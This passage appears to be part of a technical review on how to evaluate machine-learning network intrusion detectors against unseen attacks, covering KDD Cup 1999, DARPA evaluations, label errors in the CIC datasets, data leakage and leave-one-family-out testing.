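The best-known early case of classifiers failing on new attacks is the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest. According to the UCI KDD Archive, its data came from nine weeks of traffic on a network that Lincoln Laboratory set up to imitate one at a US Air Force base, with attacks added. Contestants trained classifiers on labelled connection records and submitted predictions for a separate test set. According to OpenML, a public collection of datasets, the test data have a different distribution from the training data and include attack types that the training data lack.

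Classifiers did well on floods and scans but missed most remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider gains access to an account, for example by guessing its password. In a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account takes full control of the machine.

Sabhnani and Serpen (2004), in *Why machine learning algorithms fail in misuse detection on KDD intrusion detection*, argued that a better algorithm would not solve this. They swapped the training and test sets, ran further tests on the two combined, and compared the decision rules that a tree learned from each. They concluded that in these two categories the training and test data represented different targets under the same name, so a classifier could learn the training target perfectly and still fail on the test data.

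Bouzida and Cuppens traced the failure to particular attacks. Their decision tree missed 99.97% of the new remote-to-local attacks. Two types of these attacks made up 12,108 of the 16,189 remote-to-local connections in the test set. Both used SNMP, a protocol for monitoring routers and other equipment. In *snmpguess*, the attacker sent a router more than 30,000 requests with different passwords until one worked. Some of the 41 features in each connection record described logins to services such as telnet, but none showed whether an SNMP password was correct. In *snmpgetattack*, the attacker came back with the correct password and monitored the router, just as its administrator would.

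Bouzida and Cuppens then trained a decision tree on the test set itself, so none of these attacks was new to it. It still labelled only 63% of the remote-to-local connections correctly, and most of its errors were SNMP attacks that it classified as normal. Much of the original failure therefore came from the features, which lacked the information needed to recognise the attacks, so training on labelled examples could not fix it.

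The user-to-root attacks were missed for a different reason. The standard tree classified 189 of the 228 test connections as normal. Many of them matched no rule, so they received the algorithm's closed-world default label, "normal". When Bouzida and Cuppens changed the default to "new", the number missed fell to 50. The tree's rules had already separated the newly detected attacks from the known classes, and only the default label had caused them to be missed. The same change may not work with other algorithms. Fan and colleagues had tried it with theirs and reported that it did not perform reasonably.

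The contest's traffic was simulated and is now almost 30 years old, so it is a poor guide to how often a modern detector would miss a new attack. It does show that a low score on unseen attacks can have several causes. An evaluator can tell these causes apart by adding the missing attacks to the training data, as Bouzida and Cuppens did, and checking whether the detector then learns them.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

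In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation and spam filtering but, despite years of research, was rarely used in working intrusion detection systems. They mainly criticized anomaly detection, but their argument begins with a point about classifiers.

Their first premise is that machine learning is better at recognizing activity similar to what it has seen than at spotting activity that doesn't belong. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, then looks for more of each. A detector for new attacks has no examples of those attacks to learn from. Its developer can train it on other attacks, which leads to the problems described above, or on benign traffic alone. Training on benign traffic alone requires an almost perfect model of normal activity, because the detector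 will mistake any normal activity missing from the model for an attack.

They add that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other applications. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can compromise a whole organisation. On a network with ten million flows a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce up to 10,000 false alarms daily.

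Benign traffic is also more varied than people expect. Sommer and Paxson note that even basic properties, such as the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications, can change enormously over seconds or hours. Unusual but harmless traffic is therefore common. Zaro makes a similar observation about his anomaly detectors, which could flag an attack only if they ranked it as more unusual than 99% of benign flows.

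Finally, after a detector flags unusual activity, an analyst still has to work out what happened and whether it broke the organisation's rules. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap. The rules vary between organisations; for example, file sharing may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a company. Bouzida and Cuppens had this problem with their "new" label, which they acknowledged could also apply to harmless activity that the tree had never seen. They left the diagnosis to future work.

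Sommer and Paxson concluded from these premises that finding attacks is fundamentally harder for machine learning than the tasks it had succeeded at. They did not claim it was impossible, and they advised researchers to choose a narrow, well-understood target. The first premise follows from how classifiers learn, so more computing power or a larger model does not remove it. But the burden of false alarms could change, because it depends on how much work each one takes to investigate.

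### How new is a new attack?

The usual objection is that unseen attacks often share features with known ones. According to the KDD contest's description of its data, some experts believe that most new attacks are variants of known ones and that knowledge of the known attacks can be enough to catch the variants. If they are right, a detector may mostly need to recognise attacks similar to those it has already seen.

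Classifiers can detect some new attacks, especially those that resemble attacks in their training data. Bouzida and Cuppens's decision tree recognised floods from tools that did not exist when its training data were recorded. Zaro cites work by Sarhan and colleagues, who withheld attack classes from training and found that their detectors caught most of them. Most of the misses were in groups of attacks whose features differed markedly from those in the training data. In Zaro's own tests, every model detected distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target together, without having trained on them. He suggests this was because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which produce similar traffic statistics.

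A classifier can recognize a new attack by its resemblance to a known one only if that resemblance appears in the features it receives. SNMP password guessing has the same purpose as the telnet password guessing in the KDD training data, and a security analyst would group the two together. But in the connection records, the SNMP version looked like ordinary router traffic, and the classifier labeled it normal.

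## Preparing the data and measuring performance on known attacks

An in-distribution test checks whether a detector can recognise known attacks, which an evaluator needs to know before testing it on unseen ones. Errors in the data or a careless split into training and test sets can make the scores much less meaningful than they seem.

### Three staged datasets

Most evaluations use traffic that researchers staged, because they then know when each attack took place. For CIC-IDS2017, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity ran software that imitated the web browsing, email and file transfers of 25 users. Monday's recording contains only this benign traffic. From Tuesday to Friday, the institute added scheduled attacks. For example, password guessing against a file-transfer (FTP) service ran from 9:20 to 10:20 on Tuesday. SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a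 web request, took two minutes. Most attacks ran only once, and most came from the same machine.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes a larger successor, which the institute built on Amazon's cloud platform with Canada's Communications Security Establishment. Fifty machines attacked a simulated company with 420 computers and 30 servers over ten days of recording. Some attacks, including SQL injection, ran on two days.

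UNSW-NB15 is older, from 2015. UNSW, an Australian university, used a commercial traffic generator called IXIA PerfectStorm to produce benign traffic and nine types of attack. The generator also supplied the correct labels, according to fkie-cad's *unsw nb15*, a set of notes on the dataset.

| Dataset | Records | Classes, including benign | Largest attack class | Smallest attack class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
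| CIC-IDS2017 | 2.8 million | 15 | DoS Hulk, 230,124 | Heartbleed, 11 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 16 million | 15 | DDoS (several tools combined), 1,263,933 | SQL injection, 87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2.5 million | 10 | Generic, 215,481 | Worms, 174 |

Benign flows make up at least 80% of each dataset, and the attack classes differ greatly in size. If an evaluator sets aside 30% of the 11 Heartbleed flows for testing, the test set has only three, so a single miss lowers the Heartbleed detection rate by 33 percentage points.

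### Errors in the CIC datasets

For several years, researchers largely accepted the CIC-IDS2017 records without checking them. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the recorded packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that had converted the packets into flows.

Engelen and colleagues found that CICFlowMeter mishandled the end of TCP connections. Each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending, and the connection closes only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The packets that followed, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. They call these extra flows "TCP appendices", which made up 25.9% of the dataset. The program also ignored reset packets, which end a connection abruptly, and it sometimes swapped a flow's source and destination.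 Because the labels depended on direction, a swap could cause an attack flow to be labelled "benign".

The institute also labelled every flow between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during the scheduled period as an attack, whatever it contained. Many of these flows carried no attack. For instance, the botnet's controller rejected two out of three connections from infected machines. Engelen and colleagues relabelled flows as "Attempted" if the attacker had opened or tried to open a connection but sent no data through it. They exempted port scans, which don't need to send data.

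They then trained a random forest on the original and corrected versions, using a random 75% of the flows each time and counting "Attempted" flows as benign.

| Class | Original flows | Corrected flows | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
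| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 on both versions, so it did not show these differences. On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic by its reset packets, which indicate a failed connection and have little to do with botnets.

Relabelling cannot fix the fault in Hulk, the largest attack class in the dataset. The Hulk program is supposed to overwhelm a web server by keeping connections open, but the version the institute used asked the server to close each one. Engelen and colleagues therefore consider the attack ineffective and the class unusable for its intended purpose.

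In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found many more errors in both CIC datasets. They rebuilt the flows from the packets and published their labelling code, which the institute had never done. According to their instructions in *CNS2022 Code*, one folder of the 2018 recordings contains a stray copy of the previous day's traffic, which leads to duplicate flows unless the user deletes it. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* found duplicated and out-of-order packets, and attacks that the institute had carried out but not labelled correctly.

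Evaluators can now choose among several repaired versions. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists improved releases of both CIC datasets, as well as LYCOS-IDS2017, whose makers produced it with a reimplemented flow program. None of these versions makes the 2017 traffic less artificial. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the patched CICFlowMeter lacks a standard active timeout, which flow exporters in real networks use to split a long connection into several records. A detector trained on its output may therefore receive records that split long connections differently once it is deployed.

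### Cleaning the data in order

Zaro's preparation of CIC-IDS2017 is a good example because he gives a count for most stages. He began with the corrected release from Liu and colleagues and treated "Attempted" flows as benign, as they recommend.

Next he removed the fields that identify a flow (its addresses, ports, timestamp and ID number). The institute's firewall replaced the attacker's address with its own internal one, 172.16.0.1, on the way to the victim. A classifier with access to source addresses could therefore flag most of the attacks by checking for that value. Engelen and colleagues consider it debatable whether to remove the destination port, since it indicates which service a client wants. In this dataset, however, the Heartbleed attack used port 444, an unusual port that a classifier could use to detect it.

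In the original release, some information about absolute time remains even after the timestamp column is deleted. Engelen and colleagues found that CICFlowMeter's "active" and "idle" features, which should describe pauses within a flow, also encoded the absolute time. A model could have used them to infer when an attack was scheduled. The corrected version of CICFlowMeter fixes this.

Zaro then deleted rows with missing or infinite values, which left 2,099,971 flows. He removed exact duplicates, meaning flows with identical features and the same label, and discarded all flows whose features also appeared under a different label, which left 1,715,197. Only 28 of the 384,774 removed flows had conflicting labels. Removing the timestamps before looking for duplicates matters, because flows that differ only in their timestamps would not otherwise count as duplicates.

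Campos started from the same 2,099,971 flows but kept the duplicates. Comparing his class counts with Zaro's shows where the duplicates were:

| Class | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,594,540 | 1,432,904 |
| Port scans and infiltration | 230,869 | 7,731 |
| Denial of service, including Heartbleed | 171,645 | 171,645 |
| Distributed denial of service | 95,144 | 95,144 |
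| FTP and SSH password guessing | 6,933 | 6,933 |
| Botnet | 736 | 736 |
| Web attacks | 104 | 104 |
| **Total** | **2,099,971** | **1,715,197** |

Removing duplicates eliminated about 97% of the flows in the scan and infiltration row. A scan consists of thousands of tiny probes, so many of its records are bound to be identical. No other attack lost any flows, but their flows may still be very similar, because CICFlowMeter measures time in microseconds and a tiny difference in timing is enough to stop two flows from counting as duplicates.

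Newer datasets need the same treatment. In *A Structural Analysis of Intrusion Detection System Datasets and Practical Implications*, da Silva, de Souza Silva and colleagues examined five that the Canadian institute has distributed since 2023. Exact duplicates made up half or slightly more of the records in three of them and 3% in another, while the last had none. Label conflicts can also be far more common than in Zaro's data. In 46.8 million records from connected devices, *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found 533,528 sets of feature values with more than one label. Only 905 of these had both benign and attack labels. The rest had different attack labels, which is a problem for a classifier that names the attack but not for one that only separates attacks from benign traffic.

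Evaluators must divide the data into training and test sets before the last step, scaling. Neural networks and some other models work better when all features have a similar range, so evaluators commonly subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If they calculate these values from the whole dataset, information about the test flows leaks into training. Zaro calculated them from the training sample and applied them unchanged to the rest. Evaluators must also use only the training data to choose which features to keep. *ST-GAT* (2026) cites an experiment by Bouke and Abdullah, who prepared three datasets with and without this kind of leakage and trained six classifiers on each. The leaky versions gave higher but unreliable accuracy, and some algorithms were more sensitive to the leakage than others.

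### Three ways to divide the flows

An attack campaign is one continuous run of an attack, such as the 20-minute distributed denial-of-service attack on the Friday of CIC-IDS2017. In that attack, three machines ran the same program against the same server and produced 95,144 flows, about 80 per second, many of them almost interchangeable.

Researchers usually split a dataset by assigning each flow to the training or test set at random. Suppose 70% of flows go into training, and ten flows from one campaign are nearly identical. If one of the ten lands in the test set, the chance that the other nine do too is $0.3^9$, or about 1 in 50,000, so the detector has almost certainly trained on a near-copy of that flow. This is leakage even though no flow appears in both sets, and removing exact duplicates does not prevent it.

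| Split | How the evaluator divides the flows | What the two sets can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Each flow goes to either set by chance | Near-identical flows from every campaign |
| By time | Earlier flows for training, later ones for testing | Two parts of a campaign that spans the boundary |
| By campaign | Each campaign goes entirely to one set | The network, and often the attacking machine and tool |

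*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured the effect on traffic from connected devices. With identifying fields removed, a tree-based classifier detected 79.7% of attack flows when each capture file was kept entirely in either the training or the test set, and 93.7% under a random split. F1 averaged over the classes was about 88% both times, because the random split also produced more false alarms. Leakage doesn't always raise every score, so an evaluator can't rule it out by checking only one.

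A split by time is closer to real use than a random split, because in real use a detector trains on past traffic and runs on future traffic. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends it for that reason. But if the boundary falls in the middle of an attack campaign, near-identical flows still end up on both sides. Overlapping windows cause a similar problem for detectors that process sequences of flows. If each window contains 100 flows and starts ten flows after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 90 flows, and a boundary between them puts those 90 flows in both sets.

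Evaluators can also group flows by attacking machine, as *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) proposes after finding that flows from the same user in CIC-IDS2017 are very similar. However, that dataset has so few attacking machines that this method produces few groups to split.

### Withholding whole campaigns

Campos compared the random split with a split by campaign. He first reproduced common practice by training four standard classifiers on a random 70% of the original CIC-IDS2017 data. For the stricter test, he used random forests and XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. He trained on all campaigns but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each campaign. Where the data did not identify campaigns, he used recording days as an approximation. These are the best results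 for separating attacks from benign traffic:

| Data and split | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random | Random forest | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017, by campaign | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, by campaign | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, by campaign | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

Faulty records must account for a large part of the fall in F1 from 0.997 to 0.596. Campos attributes much of the fall to leakage, but F1 is still 0.949 on the corrected data, where the campaigns are just as separate.

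Port scans are probably one reason. Campos merged them with infiltration, an attack that starts from a compromised machine inside the network. The merged class covered two campaigns in the original data, but by Engelen and colleagues' count, only 36 of its roughly 159,000 flows were infiltration. With the port scans withheld, the detector had almost no examples of the class to learn from. A version of the model that classifies attacks by type identified none of the class's flows correctly.

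The corrected data have a third campaign in the class and about 72,000 more flows. The added flows most likely come from a scan listed in the institute's timetable for Thursday afternoon, when a compromised Windows machine probed the other computers. If the original labels marked that scan as benign, the detector learned to treat scanning as harmless and was then tested on Friday's scan. With the right label, the detector has an example of the same kind of attack from another day. The model that names attacks then classified most of the flows in the class correctly.

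Some of the campaigns Campos withheld also used tools that were absent from training. The institute ran each denial-of-service program only once in 2017, and its two password-guessing campaigns targeted different services, FTP and SSH (which is used for remote login). The test is therefore partly out-of-distribution, so low scores on it don't show how well a detector recognises a second run of an attack it has already seen.

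In UNSW-NB15, all nine attack types occur in each of the four recorded experiments, so withholding one experiment removes no type from training. A random forest tested on the withheld experiment reached 99.3% balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and the share of benign flows it did not flag. This suggests that testing on a separate campaign does not by itself lower performance much when the detector has trained on the same attack types. But one traffic generator produced all of the attacks, so they may be unusually similar across experiments.

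Campos also changed more than the split. His random-split models used default settings and all the benign flows, while the stricter test limited tree depth and trained on fewer benign flows. XGBoost was not among the first four classifiers. For random forests alone, F1 on the original data fell from 0.997 with the random split to 0.519 in the stricter test. A random-split result for the corrected data would have isolated the effect of the split more cleanly, but he does not give one.

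On the corrected data, the simplest models did best. XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.949 with trees three levels deep to 0.863 with ten levels, and the random forest's fell from 0.905 to 0.797. Deeper trees can fit details that are specific to the training campaigns and don't help on another campaign. Fitting these details improves scores on a random split, so an evaluator who uses one to choose the depth may pick the wrong model.

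### Splitting each family by time

Zaro's near-perfect results on known attacks came from a random split. To find out how much the split contributed, he retrained three of his four models on the earliest 70% of each attack family and of the benign traffic, then tested them on the latest 30%. He again set the alarm threshold to target a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Detection, random split | Detection, split by time | False-positive rate, split by time |
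|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 1.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 1.6% |

Detection of known attacks hardly fell for the two tree-based models. The false-alarm rate rose more noticeably, to 1.6%, which is 60% higher than the evaluator planned for. Benign traffic had changed within a week, even though software generated it.

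These results look much better than Campos's, mainly because Zaro's split between training and test data falls partway through attack campaigns. In the password-guessing family, for example, the FTP attack took place on Tuesday morning and the SSH attack that afternoon. By Engelen and colleagues' counts, the earliest 70% of the family, used for training, contains all of the FTP flows and roughly 900 SSH flows. The test set then consists of about 2,100 more SSH flows from the same hour, machine and program. Campos withheld the SSH attack completely, so his detector had to recognise it from FTP alone.

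Zaro's boundary happens to leave one program, GoldenEye, entirely in the test period because it ran last on Wednesday morning. GoldenEye accounts for only about 15% of the later denial-of-service flows, so it has a limited effect on the result.

The two studies also used different data and measures. Zaro's detection rates of 96.2% to 99.8% are on corrected data, so they are best compared with Campos's recall of 91.2% on the same release, not his F1 of 0.596 on the original data. The gap of 5 to 9 points is plausible for a test that sometimes withholds a tool.

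### Using the score

Zaro calls his random-split scores "a ceiling, not an estimate of field performance". The test flows come from the same week, network and campaigns as the training flows, advantages that a deployed detector doesn't have. The ceiling is a practical expectation rather than a mathematical bound, but Campos's results by campaign and on other datasets support it.

Accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 is also of little use for choosing between detectors, because a simple model already scores so close to the maximum that a more elaborate one has almost no room to improve. The maximum is below 100% because some identical inputs carry different labels, and no model can classify all of them correctly. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) calculated this limit and compared it with the score of a simple baseline model. The baseline reached 99.84% out of a possible 99.97% on CIC-IDS2017,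 and 98.31% out of 99.17% on UNSW-NB15.

Some high scores should make an evaluator suspicious. Campos's models detected a surprisingly large share of cross-site scripting in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, even though flow records omit the web content that would reveal the attack. He suspects the models learned some side effect of how the institute staged it.

The in-distribution test is most informative when a detector fails it. In Engelen and colleagues' corrected data, the random forest missed all three SQL injection flows in its test set, despite having trained on the other nine. If an evaluator withheld that class from training and the forest missed it again, the result would not show how well the forest detects new attacks.

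## Withholding attack classes: how to build the out-of-distribution test

After confirming that a detector can learn a set of attacks, an evaluator can remove some of them from the training data and check whether the detector still catches them. Researchers have run such tests since 1998, at first by reserving certain attacks for the test data and now by removing each attack family from the training data in turn.

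### Test-only attacks in the DARPA evaluations

*Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the 1998 evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran with sponsorship from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The evaluation used a simulated Air Force network whose traffic later supplied the KDD Cup. Six research groups used seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled to write rules or train classifiers. They then received two weeks of unlabelled traffic containing 120 attacks and returned a list of the connections they believed to be malicious.

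Fifteen attack types appeared only in the test data. Eleven were new or recent attacks, and the laboratory invented the other four by looking for weaknesses that nobody had exploited. In one of these, HTTP-tunnel, a victim machine contacted a web server once a day, and the attacker hid commands in ordinary-looking replies.

At ten false alarms a day, the top two systems in each category detected an average of 63% to 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. They did about as well on new probes and new user-to-root attacks, but detected an average of less than 25% of new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. In their abstract, Lippmann and colleagues say the best systems missed roughly half of the new attacks in these two categories. That figure may count attack types rather than individual attacks, since the top three systems all completely missed nine of the 15 new types,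 including the four the laboratory had invented.

The laboratory designed a second evaluation mainly to test new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports that eight groups received three weeks of training data, with attacks in only one of those weeks. The evaluation used 58 attack types, and every system completely missed the same ten. The best system in each category detected an average of 72% of the old attacks and 19% of the new ones. "New" meant new since 1998, and a few of these attacks appeared in the training data, so the 19% is not strictly a score on unseen attacks. The laboratory also disguised some of the 1998 attacks to make them harder to notice, but it reported those results separately, so the score for new attacks excluded them.

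In both evaluations, the developers did not know which attacks were coming, an advantage that later tests lack. The evaluations' weakness is that they compared old attacks with different, new ones. Some of the new attacks in 1998 were conspicuous. For example, mailbomb sent about 10,000 identical emails to one user within seconds, yet almost every system missed it, so novelty is a likely explanation. HTTP-tunnel, however, might have escaped even a detector trained on it.

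### KDD Cup 1999 as a held-out test

The KDD Cup inherited this design. Its training set contains 24 attack types, and its test set adds another 14, according to the UCI KDD Archive. The mix of attacks also changed, and UC San Diego's *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* notes that remote-to-local attacks made up 0.23% of the training examples and 5.20% of the test examples. The winning entry recognised 1,360 of the 16,189 remote-to-local connections, or 8.4%, while a simple method that copies the label of the most similar training example recognised 95. These low scores reflect the changed mix and uninformative features as well as the new attack types.

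Fraunhofer FKIE's *KDD Cup 1999* reports that denial of service accounts for more than 70% of the test data, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well a detector handles the 14 attack types that appear only in the test set. An evaluator who wants to use this dataset as a held-out test has to score those types separately.

Researchers still do this. *Jev-IDS* (2026) uses NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of the same data, and counts 300 of its 1,126 test attacks as novel because their specific types are missing from the training data. The training data can still include other types from the same broad category, so a "novel" flood may closely resemble a known one. These attacks have also been public for more than 25 years, so a developer can look up which ones earlier systems missed and design features to catch them, which nobody could do in the original contest.

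### Leaving out one family at a time

In a leave-one-family-out test, the evaluator scores the same attack flows twice, once with a detector that trained on their family and once with a detector that did not. Any difference between the two scores cannot come from a difference between the attacks. Zaro followed this procedure on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data:

1. Divide the benign flows into training, validation and test sets. Divide each attack family into training and test sets.
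2. Train the detector on all the families and record its detection rate on each family's test flows.
3. Choose one family. Remove it from the training data and from anything used to choose features, settings or the alarm threshold.
4. Retrain the detector from scratch on the same benign training flows and the remaining families.
5. Reset the alarm threshold using only the benign validation flows.
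6. Score the withheld family's test flows and the benign test flows, and record the detection rate and false-positive rate.
7. Restore the family and repeat steps 3 to 6 for each of the others.
8. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, which change the split, the sampled flows and the model's starting point.

The benign data must stay the same within each run. If the evaluator drew new benign flows for each attack family, a change in the detection rate could come from a different threshold or a different model of normal traffic.

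Zaro used 80,000 benign flows for training, 20,000 for validation and 40,000 for testing. He also limited each attack family to 15,000 training flows and 5,000 test flows. The table shows what this leaves when he withholds each family:

| Withheld family | What it contains | Attack flows left in training | Withheld flows scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | Four programs | 25,826 | 5,000 |
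| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | Floods from several machines | 25,826 | 5,000 |
| Port scan | Probes of many ports | 35,440 | 2,309 |
| Password guessing | FTP and SSH attacks | 35,973 | 2,080 |
| Botnet | Traffic from infected machines | 40,311 | 221 |
| Web attack | Password guessing, cross-site scripting and SQL injection | 40,754 | 32 |

Because no flow from the withheld family enters training, near-identical flows from one campaign cannot leak into training and inflate detection of that family, even with a random split. An evaluator could also score all 104 web attack flows instead of only the 32 in the test set. Zaro scored only the test flows, which keeps the result comparable with the one from step 2.

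With four models, six families and five seeds, the procedure requires 120 retrainings. Zaro's full run, which also included thousands of attempts to evade the detectors, took only 76 minutes on one rented graphics processor.

Repeating the test with different seeds matters more for withheld attacks than for known ones. When port scans were withheld from training, Zaro's random forest detected 81% to 85% of them in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three. The average, 48%, is far from every individual result. An evaluator who used one seed would have reported either a fairly good detector or a poor one. It is therefore better to publish the individual results along with the average.

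### Withholding a class or a family

If an evaluator withholds only Hulk, the other three denial-of-service programs in CIC-IDS2017 stay in training. This is a fair test of whether the detector would catch a new tool for a known kind of attack. It is easier for the detector than a test that withholds the whole family, and presenting the result as detection of an entirely new kind of attack would be misleading.

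Withholding a campaign usually removes even less, because another run of the same attack stays in training. Campos points out that this requires at least two recordings of each attack. If an attack ran only once, removing its campaign removes the whole class, and a classifier that has to name the attack cannot name it correctly. He merged similar classes where that solved the problem and left the other affected classes out of that part of his evaluation.

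Even a whole attack family may resemble another in the dataset, and training on one may help a detector catch the other but not vice versa. Zaro's table lists DoS and DDoS as separate families, although both can flood a server with traffic. His neural networks caught the withheld DDoS flows when DoS was still in the training data, but they did not catch DoS after training on DDoS.

Password guessing has a similar problem. The dataset puts password guessing against FTP and SSH in one family, but groups guessing against a website's login page with the web attacks. Withholding the password-guessing family therefore leaves a few examples of the same technique in the training data, labeled as web attacks.

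To test detection of an entirely new kind of flood, the evaluator could withhold DoS and DDoS together. Under Zaro's limits, this would leave 10,826 attack flows in training, about a quarter of the original number. This result is worth reporting alongside those for the separate families, because the best grouping depends on the kind of new attack the test is meant to represent. Readers also need to know what stayed in training as well as what the evaluator removed.

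### Choosing attacks by tactic and technique

Attacks can be grouped by dataset label or by the tactics and techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as gaining access to a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry* (Redino, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2022) defines a zero-day threat as a tactic or technique that nobody has encountered before.

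Redino and colleagues' system has two parts. The first trains on benign traffic and flags anything unusual. The second trains only on known attacks and classifies the flagged traffic as a known or new type. To test the second part, they aimed to withhold attacks that differed from the training attacks in both tactic and technique. They also held back different attacks from families that stayed in training, such as other botnet infections, to check that the system did not label them new. Any test of novelty detection needs this control, because a system that labelled every attack "new" would score perfectly on the new types.

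They planned a similar check across networks to separate new attacks from new environments. A known type of attack should still count as known when it comes from an unfamiliar network.

Their withheld types may not have been as distinct as they intended. The nine types in their results include botnets, ransomware, programs that steal information, and "command and control", traffic that carries an attacker's instructions to a compromised machine. Several of these labels describe the malware's purpose, and a botnet needs command-and-control traffic to operate. If the evaluator withholds command and control but keeps botnets in training, the detector may already have trained on similar connections.

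### Near and far novelty

A withheld attack is near if its features resemble those of attacks left in the training data, and far if not. The 1998 DARPA evaluation contained both kinds. The new scanning tools, saint and mscan, checked many addresses or ports in a short time, as the old tools did. The new user-to-root attacks exploited different flaws, but many still opened a command prompt with full privileges over telnet. The new remote-to-local attacks used different services and mechanisms. Systems missed almost all of them, and Lippmann and colleagues suggest this was because the training data contained nothing similar.

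Grouping attacks by technique does not always produce the same groups as comparing their features, as the SNMP password guessing in the KDD data showed. An evaluator therefore has to measure how similar attacks are in the features that the detector receives.

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because one can picture each distribution as a pile of earth and ask how far, on average, the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other. For a single feature, it is

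$$W(u,v)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|F_u(x)-F_v(x)\right|\,dx$$

where $F_u(x)$ and $F_v(x)$ are the shares of each distribution at or below $x$. For example, suppose three known attacks have scaled durations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three withheld attacks have 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each value has to move by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5.

Sarhan and colleagues withheld each of the nine attack classes in UNSW-NB15 in turn. Each time, they calculated the distance between the training and test sets on each of 45 features and averaged the results. The average was around 0.2 for most classes, about 0.5 for Exploits and Fuzzers (which send random data to crash a system), and 1.0 for Generic. Sarhan and colleagues concluded that a large distance explains poor detection.

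The evidence that more distant attack classes are harder to detect is mixed. Both models missed most of the withheld Fuzzers flows, as expected from the distance of that class. But the neural network caught 96% of the Generic flows, even though Generic was twice as distant.

Part of the trouble may be how they calculated the distance. By their definitions, the test set contains the known classes as well as the withheld one. Let $K$ be a feature's distribution among the known classes and $N$ its distribution in the withheld class, which makes up a share $p$ of the test set. If the known classes look the same in both sets, then

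$$W\big(K,\ (1-p)K+pN\big)=p\,W(K,N)$$

The distance is therefore larger for bigger classes, regardless of how much they differ from the other attacks. Generic accounts for about two thirds of the attack flows in UNSW-NB15, while Worms accounts for about one in 1,800. Worms would almost certainly have a low distance even if worms looked nothing like the other attacks. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the known attacks with the withheld class alone.

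The published values also seem to be relative. Sarhan and colleagues scaled every feature from 0 to 1, so no single distance could exceed 1. An average of 1.0 would require all 45 features to be at opposite extremes in the two sets.

A more basic limitation is that distance from the known attacks doesn't show whether a new attack is closer to benign traffic. In the earlier packet-rate example, a new flood at 5,000 packets per second could be very far from the known floods and still be easy to catch, because benign traffic is even further away. A password guesser at three packets per second is hard to catch because it lies among the benign hosts. It helps to measure the distance from each withheld flow to both the nearest known attack and the nearest benign flow in the training data. If most of the withheld flows are closer to benign traffic, the detector will probably miss them. This prediction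 is rough because a trained model may ignore some features and rely heavily on others.

Distances between features cannot account for evidence that the features leave out. For the 1999 DARPA evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues compared where each attack left traces with what each system examined. One attack forged messages in ARP, the protocol that machines on a local network use to find each other's hardware addresses. Many systems did not monitor ARP, so they could not have caught it. This kind of analysis can predict some misses before anyone runs an experiment, but it cannot show that a detector will catch an attack, because the attack may look too much like normal activity even when the evidence is available.

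### Keeping the withheld family out of every decision

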